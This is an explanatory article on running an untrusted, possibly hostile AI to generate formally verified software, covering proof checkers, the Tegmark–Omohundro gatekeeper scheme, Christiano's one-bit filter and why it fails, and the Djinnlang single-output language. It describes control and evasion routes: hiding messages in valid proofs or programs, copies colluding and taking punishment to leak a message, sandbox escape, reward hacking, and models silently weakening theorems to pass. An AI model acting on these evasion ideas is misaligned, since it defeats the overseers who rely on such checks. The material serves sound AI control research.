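# Dangers of running a powerful untrusted AI to generate verified software

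## How a checked proof can replace trust in whoever wrote a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written description of what it must do. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them. For decades few people did this, because they had to write the proofs by hand. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq. In February 2026 the same developer watched an AI coding agent write a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

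Easily produced proofs make it possible to use an AI system that nobody trusts. A very capable system, called the generator, searches for programs and their proofs. Its users require a machine-checkable proof with every program and run only the programs whose proofs pass. If the scheme works, users need to know what each proof establishes, but not what the generator's goals are. The remaining dangers depend on the details of how the scheme is implemented.

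### Specifying a sorting routine

A specification is a statement in formal logic of what a program must do. For example, a sorting routine receives a list of numbers and should return them in ascending order. An obvious first attempt at its specification is that, for any two positions i < j in the output, the number at i is no larger than the number at j.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could break the rule. It is easy to write a specification with this gap. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), defines a type of sorted lists in which every element comes with a proof that it is no larger than the next, and the first list the definition admits is the empty one.

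A second condition closes the gap by requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring equally often in both. Given 3, 1, 3, the routine must now return one 1 and two 3s in order, so the only correct output is 1, 3, 3. For plain numbers, the two conditions together fully determine the output.

The two conditions constrain only the returned list. They don't limit running time or memory, so a routine could try possible orderings of its input until it found one that was in order, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. If the programming language lets a routine open a network connection, the routine could also send the list to a stranger without violating either condition. A free choice is anything about the generator's output that the specification leaves the generator to decide, such as the algorithm. If the routine sorts customer records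 by age, the returned list also contains free choices, because two customers of the same age can appear in either order.

Specifications for real software have the same character. In June 2026 the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the proof system Lean, presented a version of the compression library zlib that an AI system had converted to Lean and proved correct. The theorem is that, for any data up to a stated maximum size, compressing and then decompressing returns the original data. That is well worth having. But a pair of routines that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it too, since nothing in the theorem requires the compressed file to be smaller. (The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, so it is no such sham, but the theorem alone would not tell anyone that.)

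### Proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. Insertion sort shows how a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The routine sets the first number aside, sorts the rest by the same method, and puts the number back just before the first element that is at least as large. Given an empty list, it returns an empty list, which is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. If the routine sorts every list of n numbers correctly, it also sorts every list of n + 1 numbers correctly. By assumption, it correctly sorts the n numbers after the first. Once it inserts the first number, the list contains each number as many times as the input did, and it is still in order because everything before the inserted number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. Since the routine works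 for length 0, it works for length 1, then for length 2, and so on for every length.

A person can follow that argument but could also miss a mistake in it. A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof step by step, and its core is called the kernel. Lean is both a programming language and a proof system, and it now checks most AI-written formal proofs. A large outer layer of Lean translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language, and the kernel then checks the translation. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. They compare the arrangement to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable because the kernel checks only the result.

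Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, because a checker reads a single string of symbols while a generator has to search for one that works. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, and even with an alphabet of two symbols there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of length 100. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, a manifesto for controlling AI by proof, cite Metamath, whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. (Lean's kernel can be slower, since it sometimes has to carry out computations within a proof.) Search has no comparable bound. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists. A generator may therefore fail to find a proof for a correct program. Capable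 generators narrow the search by guessing where to look, a skill the checker doesn't need.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to mean what it says. Freer and Subramanian call the kernel the only component that anyone must trust. That is fair for the logic, but the whole process also depends on other software and on how the user runs it. Comparator is a tool for checking proofs from hostile sources, and its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists four conditions for relying on its result: the sandbox that isolates the submission must work, the submission must not exploit a bug to escape from it, the kernel must be correct, and the user must not run the tool from a privileged account. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the instructions for checking a Lean proof about error-correcting codes, warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious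 code anywhere in the software or the proof files can compromise the verification or destroy files on the machine.

### The pipeline

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, a way to accept a stranger's program on the strength of a proof. A machine's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may touch only certain parts of memory. Whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys the policy, and the machine checks the proof before running the program. The check requires no signature and no information about the author. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the altered package passes only if the altered code still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried this on network packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming data to keep. Each filter had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds,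 and then ran at full speed inside the operating system. They could generate the proofs automatically for these small filters, but doing the same for software in general remained one of the main obstacles.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI to remove that obstacle. In their scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, and people keep control of the specification. With a powerful generator, the process works as follows.

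1. People write a specification and store it where the generator cannot change it.
2. The generator searches for a program and for a proof that the program meets the specification. It can submit drafts to a checker, read the error messages and try again, for hours or weeks without supervision.
3. The generator returns one program and one proof.
4. The checker accepts or rejects the pair. If it rejects, nobody runs the program.
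5. A compiler translates the accepted program into machine code.
6. A computer runs the result, with whatever access its owners give it.

In the fourth step, the checker must compare the theorem in the returned proof with the one that people wrote, as well as check each inference. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", and lets proof writers add their own axioms. Freer and Subramanian recommend a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A clean proof depends on at most three standard axioms, and any placeholder appears in the list.

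Engineers already use parts of this process on production software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process that translates existing cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, takes the specifications from formal libraries, and uses two AI provers to supply the proofs. Klaus et al. argue that the AI's output cannot compromise soundness because the Lean kernel checks every proof. However, their provers work on existing code, and a generator that also writes the program can make far more choices.

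### A proof that nobody could read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* judged to be probably more Lean code than people had ever written. No person could read it, and Alpöge admitted to not yet understanding all of its arguments.

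A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the precautions. The verifiers ran several independently written checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also checked an inert export of the proof, which isolated the checkers from any malicious code in the source files.

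Checking the proof took far less time than the six weeks of search, and it gave near-certainty about an argument that nobody had read. Compiling the original files, which includes translating them into the kernel's minimal language, took about 21 hours on a large cloud machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that one independent checker then accepted the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. On 25 November other Anthropic staff, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, and it passed the checkers too.

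### Where danger can remain

Some of the danger arises during training, before anyone writes a specification. Developers can make a generator good at proofs by training it against a verifier, which is reinforcement learning where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a test suite. The generator may learn reward hacking, earning the reward in a way the trainers did not intend, and may carry this habit into its later work.

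The checker examines what the generator returns, but not what the generator does on the computers that run it during the search. The search lasts six weeks, which is a long time for a powerful system to be running. Limiting what it can do on those computers requires containment, the measures that keep a running AI system from affecting anything outside its computing environment.

An AI that generates verified software can choose among many valid programs and proofs. For example, the two Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis differ in length by a factor of more than two hundred, and the kernel accepts both. The AI could choose a program that meets its specification but does harm that the specification doesn't rule out, such as a sorting routine that also sends its input to a stranger. It could also encode a hidden message in its choice of valid program or proof.

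The checker may have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Checking a proof with independent kernels helps because two separate programs are unlikely to share the same bug. The rest of the trusted base matters more for software than for mathematics, because a program must still be compiled and run on physical hardware after the checkers accept its proof. There it may leak information through a side channel, such as its running time or power use.

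The specification still has to be trusted. A formal statement that does not say what its writers meant is a misformalisation, and "the output is in order" was a small example. The risk was lower for the Riemann hypothesis because its formal statement fits on one line and was in Mathlib before Alpöge used it. Nobody has a comparable one-line specification for an operating system or a power grid. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write such specifications with help from advanced AI, to make sure that nothing desirable is missing, but an untrusted AI that helps can influence what the proof has to establish.

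## The case that a checked proof makes the generator's motives irrelevant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, have made the fullest case for accepting code from an untrusted generator. They expect AI systems that can hack and persuade better than any person, and they assume that some of these systems will be hostile. They think training AI towards human preferences is valuable but inadequate against hostile systems. They rely instead on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

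The generator's motives would then stop mattering, because a proof covers every input, while tests cover only some. A hostile programmer who knows which thousand inputs the users will try can write code that behaves well on those inputs and badly on the rest, so a passed test reassures the users only if they already trust the programmer. A proof checker is sound if every program whose proof it accepts meets its specification. That definition doesn't refer to the generator, so a valid proof is worth the same whether it comes from a colleague or a saboteur. Omohundro has told critics that the scheme doesn't depend on trustworthy AI at all.

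### The parts of the programme

Tegmark (2025) used "vericoding" in the talk *Provably Safe AI* to mean having an AI write both the code and its proof from a human-written formal specification. The name is a play on "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in plain English and accepts the code the AI writes.

Omohundro extends the idea from programs to actions. He argues that an AI system may run any computation, as long as it must submit its solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper, a component between the system and the things its output could affect, checks the proof and blocks any solution that fails.

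In Omohundro's example, a biosafety board would list the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may make, and the gatekeeper would release an order to the machine only with a proof that the sequence is on the list. Nobody has to define "harmless to humans" in logic, because the board has already made that judgement for each sequence.

A software gatekeeper is useless if someone can run the machine without it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the check into hardware. They imagine aircraft that cannot fly into buildings and AI chips that run only code with a proof of compliance. In their main scenario, terrorists use AI to design and spread a virus. The plot would have to pass separate checks at the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones. Chips could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so an authority could shut down AI systems by withholding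 the tokens.

The most speculative part concerns neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone can verify a large language model directly, because its inner workings are too messy. But they argue that the advantage of neural networks is in learning, and that ordinary software could run a learned algorithm just as efficiently. They therefore propose extracting what a network has learned and re-implementing it as verifiable code. To extract it, either the network would explain what it learned, as a human scientist can, or another AI would study the network's internals.

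In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described training a network with a colleague to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, which loops over the digits and carries where necessary. They translated the code into Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The demonstration shows that extraction is possible for a simple algorithm. In the 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. If that is wrong, the most capable systems would be the hardest to replace with verified programs.

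### What the argument needs

The conclusion that the generator's motives don't matter depends on four premises: the checker is sound, the specification rules out the harms people care about, the rest of the trusted base works, and the generator can act only through checked output.

Tegmark and Omohundro respond most convincingly to doubts about the checker, because a checker can be short enough for people to read in full, as Metamath's is. In practice, engineers use larger checkers, such as Lean's kernel.

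The specification matters more with a hostile generator than with an ordinary programmer. The generator's goals cannot make S(p) false, but they can influence which of the many programs that satisfy S it delivers. A careless programmer would rarely write a harmful one by accident, whereas a hostile generator would look for one. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and propose starting with easier rules, such as requiring valid credentials for access to a computer. Omohundro expects the first gatekeepers to enforce digital versions of existing rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories. Critics reply that nobody can write the most important specifications.

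Tegmark and Omohundro mostly offer a research agenda for the trusted base. Their open problems include proving that a device will detect tampering, building sensors whose readings people can rely on, and designing chips that inspectors can check for hidden flaws. They cite an attack in which a capacitor hidden in a chip gains charge from a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. A proof about the software would not reveal it. Omohundro accepts that software proofs are enough only against an adversary confined to the intended digital channels, and that defending against any other adversary requires a formal model of the physical device.

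The last premise is that the generator has no other way to act. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, which is why Omohundro can allow the generator any computation. But the computation runs on real machines, and escapes during testing make it risky to assume that its effects stay there. The rule that chips run only certified code also creates a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's own scheme. The generator is presumably a neural network of the kind they consider too messy to verify, so the chips could not run it without an exception. One solution would be to certify the ordinary software around the network by proving that the network's output can reach only the checker. That proof would still assume that the chips behave as modelled.

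An AI might also avoid the gatekeepers. When a critic suggested that an AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro called the issue potentially huge. Omohundro's designs for a safe end state require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is highest before that infrastructure exists.

### How well AI can now write verified code

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro named writing the code and proving it correct as the two hard steps in their scheme. Progress on both has been fast. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested nine language models on formal specifications for mostly short programs. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model in each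 language solved about 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof work to an automatic solver, whereas Lean requires an explicit proof for its kernel to check. The highest score therefore came in a language whose users must trust a large solver rather than a checker small enough for one person to read. The researchers also inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. In roughly a quarter of these cases, the proof was valid but established something other than the intended property.

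Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, argued that easy tasks had inflated such scores. They set 77 textbook algorithms as tasks, with equivalent specifications in all three languages. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. These figures exclude solutions that passed the verifier but failed a further review by a language model, which lowered the Dafny score by about 15 percentage points. Some of the rejected solutions assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

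Six months later the Lean scores were much higher. In *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent planned the program and its proof together before writing either. With Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 48.1% of the AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. A plain agent with the same model solved 39.0%, so most of the improvement over the earlier scores probably came from better models and a generous budget of up to three hours and $30 per task.

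The rise is steeper on Verina, an older set of 189 Lean tasks. Ye (2026) reports in *VERINA* that OpenAI's o3 found valid proofs for 4.9% of the tasks in a single try. The nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 25.4% between them, and the planning agent reached 77.2% with GPT-5.5. The upward direction is clear, although the conditions differed too much for an exact comparison.

Larger pieces of software were still difficult in August 2026. Li and colleagues also built tasks from 108 open-source libraries, and their best agent solved 22.2% of them. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and prove 43 whole Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit, and there were ten projects that no agent completed. The remaining specifications tended to depend on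 facts about the whole project, which an agent has to discover and prove first. Developers have since released stronger models, and the generator in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument would be stronger still, so these scores are weak evidence about whether it could produce the proofs. They also don't measure whether people could write the specifications.

### Verification of software in use

Companies have begun applying the same methods to software that people already depend on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) described how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

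According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail, and Claude turned these tests into specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that testers had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

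The proofs concern compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But Claude wrote the formal specifications itself, though from existing tests, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to control that step. The guarantees also cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, running in a simplified model of Linux.

New York Times reporter Cade Metz lists OpenAI and the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence among those that hope to verify software with Lean. &Truth raised $70 million in its first funding round (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). Inc. Russia reports that an &Truth researcher and colleagues had earlier built an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500. The same job had taken three people five months by hand. Harmonic, another startup,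 has extended its mathematical system Aristotle to programs in C and to chip designs (CNA, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*). Verified chip designs would help with the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro need, although a factory could still build a chip that differs from the design.

Most of this work checks code written without intent to deceive. It shows that proofs are becoming easier to produce, but it hardly tests whether they protect against a hostile author.

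### The comparison with unverified code

The advocates also argue that unverified code is worse. AI already writes a great deal of software without any proof, and Bursuc and colleagues cite a report from Google that over 30% of its software is made this way. Such code can do harm that nobody thought to forbid, such as carrying hidden messages or leaking data through its running time, and the AI that wrote it also had to run on somebody's computers. These dangers remain when the code comes with a proof. But unverified code can also break the rules that people did write down, and a checked proof prevents that, so on this reasoning requiring a proof removes one danger without adding any.

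Omohundro believes that the danger a proof removes is growing, because a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has flaws, and powerful AI systems will find and exploit them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own work, saying that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call proof the only path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, not that anyone can find it. A system could be safe even if its shortest safety proof is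 too long to write down. The lack of a known proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not show that a flaw exists.

The comparison with unverified code is stronger if people would run the same AI and give its programs the same access in either case, but they may not. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that developers who let AI automate their specifications may feel safer than they are. If an operator connects a program to a power grid only because it has a proof, the relevant alternative is no program at all. The proof then has to justify the whole risk of the connection, including every harm that the specification leaves out.

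## The case for leaving the generator no choice in what it outputs

A hostile generator that must return a correct program can still pick the most harmful correct one. Some people conclude that users should set the task so that only one answer can pass, and the generator must either deliver that answer or fail.

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) gave the first full statement of this view. Christiano imagined a bottled genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation. The bottle's owner can filter whatever the genie says. The obvious filter lets through only valid answers, such as a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano thought this much too risky, because a valid proof could also contain a threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence, and a program that correctly predicts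 the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

### Asking for one bit at a time

Christiano's filter checks the generator's proof and outputs only whether it is valid. Users therefore learn one bit, and they can think through everything a generator might do with it. The generator might also send information by answering early or late, so the filter accepts proofs only during a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports the result exactly when that period ends.

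Each question goes to a new copy of the generator. Afterwards the users destroy that copy, having rewarded it for a yes or punished it for a no. A copy cannot fake a yes, because the filter has to see a real proof. It can lie only by withholding a proof that it could have given, and then it loses its reward. Christiano suggested a generator that wants people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button, which is a much simpler goal to build in than concern for human welfare. (The copies would run in a sealed environment, and Christiano had earlier proposed using encryption to seal it.)

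Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the generator can find three valid proofs of some theorem: 101, 110 and 01011. Users ask the first copy of the generator for a proof of length 1 and the second for a proof of length 2, and both fail. The third copy finds a proof of length 3. The fourth cannot find a length-3 proof that begins with 0, so the first digit must be 1. The fifth finds one that begins with 10. The sixth cannot find one that begins with 100, so the proof is 101.

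The users now have the shortest proof that the generator can find. If several proofs have that length, the users have the one that comes first alphabetically, with 0 before 1. The other two proofs are just as valid, but honest copies cannot deliver them.

That took six questions for three bits, which matches Christiano's figure of about two questions per bit. At ten minutes each, the two trillion questions needed for a trillion-bit proof would take 38 million years. Christiano estimated that a cleverer method needs only about 80 questions, which would take about 13 hours. Roughly half of them find the proof's length, because halving a range of a trillion numbers 40 times narrows it to one.

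The other half of the questions, 40 or so, are needed because many valid proofs may have that length. Users add random constraints that each rule out half of all possible strings, so if 1,024 valid proofs exist, ten constraints leave about one. Users don't know how many valid proofs there are, so they use these questions to find the largest number of constraints that the generator can still meet. With that many constraints, almost certainly only one string can pass, and the filter can safely release it whole. This method yields a random valid proof instead of the alphabetically first one, but the generator still doesn't choose it.

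The commenter Vladimir Nesov asked why users shouldn't just request the shortest proof in plain English if the generator has a reason to be honest. Christiano replied that users can punish a lie only if they can detect it, and they can't tell whether the generator knew a shorter proof. With yes-or-no questions, users don't need to know what the generator knew, because a copy that withholds a proof gets the same punishment as a copy that has none.

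Even if the scheme works, it protects users only from the generator's choice of output. In Christiano's example, if almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, the alphabetically first cure probably would too.

### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

Christiano later added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*: "This scheme doesn't work at all." The scheme needs every copy to care more about its own reward than about helping later copies, and commenters had raised several objections to that premise.

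Suppose that 01011 in the example above carries a hidden message. The third copy could falsely claim to have found nothing of length 3 and accept its punishment. The next copy would truthfully report failure at length 4, and the one after it would succeed at length 5. Honest answers to the remaining questions would then lead users to 01011, so one copy's sacrifice would be enough to deliver the message. The commenter jsteinhardt described the general form of this attack, in which the copies settle on something like the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message and answer no until the questions reach it.

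The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the copies could do this without communicating. Each could work out that the others were in the same situation and follow the plan that all of them would find natural. Another commenter, jimrandomh, replied that a copy that puts avoiding punishment ahead of everything else would gain nothing from such a plan, because no favour from the others could make up for the punishment.

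A third commenter, nshepperd, suggested that the favour might take the form of a compromise, in which copies with different goals together free a system that gives each of them a small share of what it wants. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if the copies valued that share more than their reward. For the scheme to work, the copies would need goals that make human generosity now worth more than world domination later, such as producing one paperclip as soon as possible.

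The note names two commenters, cousin_it and Wei Dai. Cousin_it worried that a sealed system could consider every computable world that might contain it, infer from its own code that people run many such systems, and then conspire with the others or act just as people are about to shut it off. Someone replied that drawing such conclusions from source code might take unlimited memory and time, and that a system with those resources is a poor model of a real superintelligence. But Christiano came to have a similar worry, that a copy might turn down its reward because it suspects that it is only a simulation and that the real reward depends on its refusal. He knew of no way to prove that a rational system wouldn't reason like this.

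About two years later, Wei Dai objected that a copy doesn't know, before it starts searching, whether it will find a proof. In the example, four of the six copies fail and are punished however honest they are. A copy might therefore commit in advance to a joint plan that helps all six, and keep to it even after finding a proof. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing the post, and that the scheme doesn't work.

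None of this proves that a real system would sacrifice itself for its copies. jimrandomh's reply is strong for a copy with exactly the preferences that Christiano assumed. But jimrandomh also doubted that a real system would have those preferences, since one that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment. So the scheme, though meant for users who don't trust the generator's motives, still requires them to know that those motives have a particular form.

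### Making the generator prove that no shorter answer exists

In Christiano's scheme, the filter confirms every "yes" answer, but users have to rely on incentives for every "no" answer. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an online essay about how an untrusted AI might help to prevent a catastrophe, proposes making the generator prove its "no" answers too. The proposal relies on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier asks a powerful, untrusted prover randomly chosen questions.

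To see why random questions help, let x and y each be 0 or 1, and suppose the prover falsely claims that no values make "x and y" true. The product xy is 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so adding up xy over all four combinations counts the solutions. The true count is 1, but the prover claims it is 0.

The verifier asks the prover to add up over y only and leave x as an unknown. The correct reply is x·0 + x·1 = x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the false claim. The prover has to send something else, such as 2x − 1, whose values −1 and 1 add up to 0. The verifier then picks a random number, say 7. The prover's expression gives 13, while the verifier's own calculation gives 7, so the verifier rejects the claim. The false claim would have survived only if the verifier had picked 1, the one number at which the two expressions agree. For longer formulas,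 the verifier repeats this step for each variable. Its work grows modestly, even though every extra variable doubles the number of combinations.

The theorem IP = PSPACE equates two classes of problems. IP contains those whose answers a fast verifier can confirm by random questioning, and PSPACE contains those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the shortest, alphabetically first proof is in PSPACE, because a computer can try every string in order and forget each one before trying the next. A weak verifier can therefore confirm that a given proof is the first, whatever the generator wants. The generator can still refuse to answer, which the essay considers a potentially fatal problem because well-chosen refusals could steer the users' plans.

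The essay leaves open how much extra work the prover has to do. In the original protocol for showing that a logical formula has no solution, the prover essentially has to compute the formula's whole truth table, according to *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026). The truth table for a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ rows.

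Researchers have since greatly reduced the computation the prover needs for some methods of solving such problems. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues built a prover on binary decision diagrams, which store logical formulas in compressed form. Its running time grows in proportion to the time needed to solve the problem with those diagrams, and the chance of accepting a false answer was at most one in ten billion. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) gave the first such protocol for an early form of resolution, a technique that shows a formula has no solution by deriving a contradiction from it.

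In November 2026 Czerner and colleagues extended this to every resolution proof. In their tests, on formulas with up to 250 variables, the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver. However, the protocol needs two provers that cannot exchange information, and a verifier has no way to check this, so Czerner and colleagues warn against using it where security matters. The protocol allows the provers to agree on a strategy beforehand, so the silent coordination Yudkowsky described would do no harm. But users would have to keep two copies of a hostile generator from passing each other the verifier's questions.

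Even if the protocol takes little computation, the generator must still establish that no shorter proof exists. A commenter suggested in 2010 that users could demand a proof of this, and Christiano doubted that even a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could supply one. His own scheme required only the shortest proof the generator could find. The interactive version no longer depends on the generator's motives, but it may produce no answer for the large programs and hard theorems that people would most want.

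### Specifications that allow only one output

Users can avoid much of this difficulty by writing specifications that have only one correct answer. In 2010, jsteinhardt mentioned asking only questions with unique answers as a possible defence. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) turned the idea into a programming language in *Djinnlang*. They don't cite Christiano, but they describe their single-answer rule as a strong form of AI control, the study of how to get safe work out of models that may be trying to subvert their overseers.

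A Djinnlang programmer writes only specifications. A conventional program translates them into Dafny, a language model fills in the code and the proofs, and Dafny's verifier checks the result. Besides proving that its code is correct, the model has to prove two facts about each function's specification. Write pre(x) for the conditions that an input x must meet, and q(x, o) for the statement that o is an acceptable output for x. The first fact is that any two acceptable outputs are equal:

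∀ x, o₁, o₂. pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

The second is that every permitted input has an acceptable output:

∀ x. pre(x) ⇒ ∃ o. q(x, o)

The two-line specification for finding the largest number in a non-empty list requires the result r to be in the list and every x in the list to satisfy x ≤ r. At most one output can meet this specification. If o₁ and o₂ both do, then o₁ ≤ o₂ because o₁ is in the list, and o₂ ≤ o₁ because o₂ is in the list, so they are equal. At least one output meets it because every non-empty list of numbers has a largest element.

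Without the first line, the model could return any sufficiently large number. For the list 3, 1, 4, it could return 4, 5, or a million-digit number that encoded a message. The proof of uniqueness would fail, and Djinnlang would reject the specification. It would also reject a rule that sorts customers only by age, until the programmer said how to order two customers of the same age.

Programmers can add a tie-break where a problem has many solutions. One of the test programs solves Sudoku puzzles, and when a puzzle has several solutions, its specification requires the alphabetically first. This means that, for each empty cell, no other solution matches it in all earlier cells and has a smaller digit in that cell. Christiano's users would have had to ask a new copy of the model each time they wanted to check a condition like this. In Djinnlang, the model proves once that its code gives the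 right answer for every puzzle.

A unique output can still be the wrong one. If the programmer wrote x ≥ r by mistake, the smallest number would be the only acceptable output. But requiring a unique output does catch some mistakes, because a contradictory specification has no acceptable output and a vague one has several. Henniger and colleagues encourage programmers to state the same requirement in several ways, so that an error in one line contradicts another. They found four bugs in a draft of the specification for their own translator when the model could not complete the proofs.

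The test of the language used three programs and two models that were not allowed to change the specifications. Both models proved all 256 required statements. The table gives the time and estimated cost of the first accepted version.

| Program | Lines of specification | Statements to prove | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 61 | 1.8 hours, $51 | 13 minutes, $4.31 |
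| Data compressor | 81 | 63 | 6.3 hours, $236 | 23 minutes, $8.87 |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 132 | 1.3 hours, $73 | 13 minutes, $3.02 |

The costs are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-6 Astra figures leave out one kind of charge. The largest test was the translator itself, which Henniger and colleagues specified in 4,088 lines of Djinnlang. GPT-6 Astra proved all 2,106 statements in almost 32,000 lines of proof, which took several days and cost an estimated $1,950.

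So the rule is practical for small and medium-sized programs, at least when a single right answer is easy to describe. For example, the Djinnlang specification for the compressor requires the smallest possible number of output tokens, while the verified zlib library's theorem would also hold for routines that don't compress anything. The experiments provide less evidence about security, because neither model was trying to cause harm.

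Djinnlang also leaves the model more freedom than Christiano wanted. His scheme determines every digit that leaves the filter, whereas Djinnlang determines only what a program returns and lets the model choose the program's text, proof and speed. Those choices matter little if nobody reads the code, as Henniger and colleagues intend, and if nothing else can observe how the program runs.

They also expect that programmers will sometimes want to relax the rule, for instance for the wording of an error message, where requiring a single right answer is a nuisance. But people read error messages, so a hostile generator could exploit that freedom.

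## The case that checked output is either unsafe or of little use

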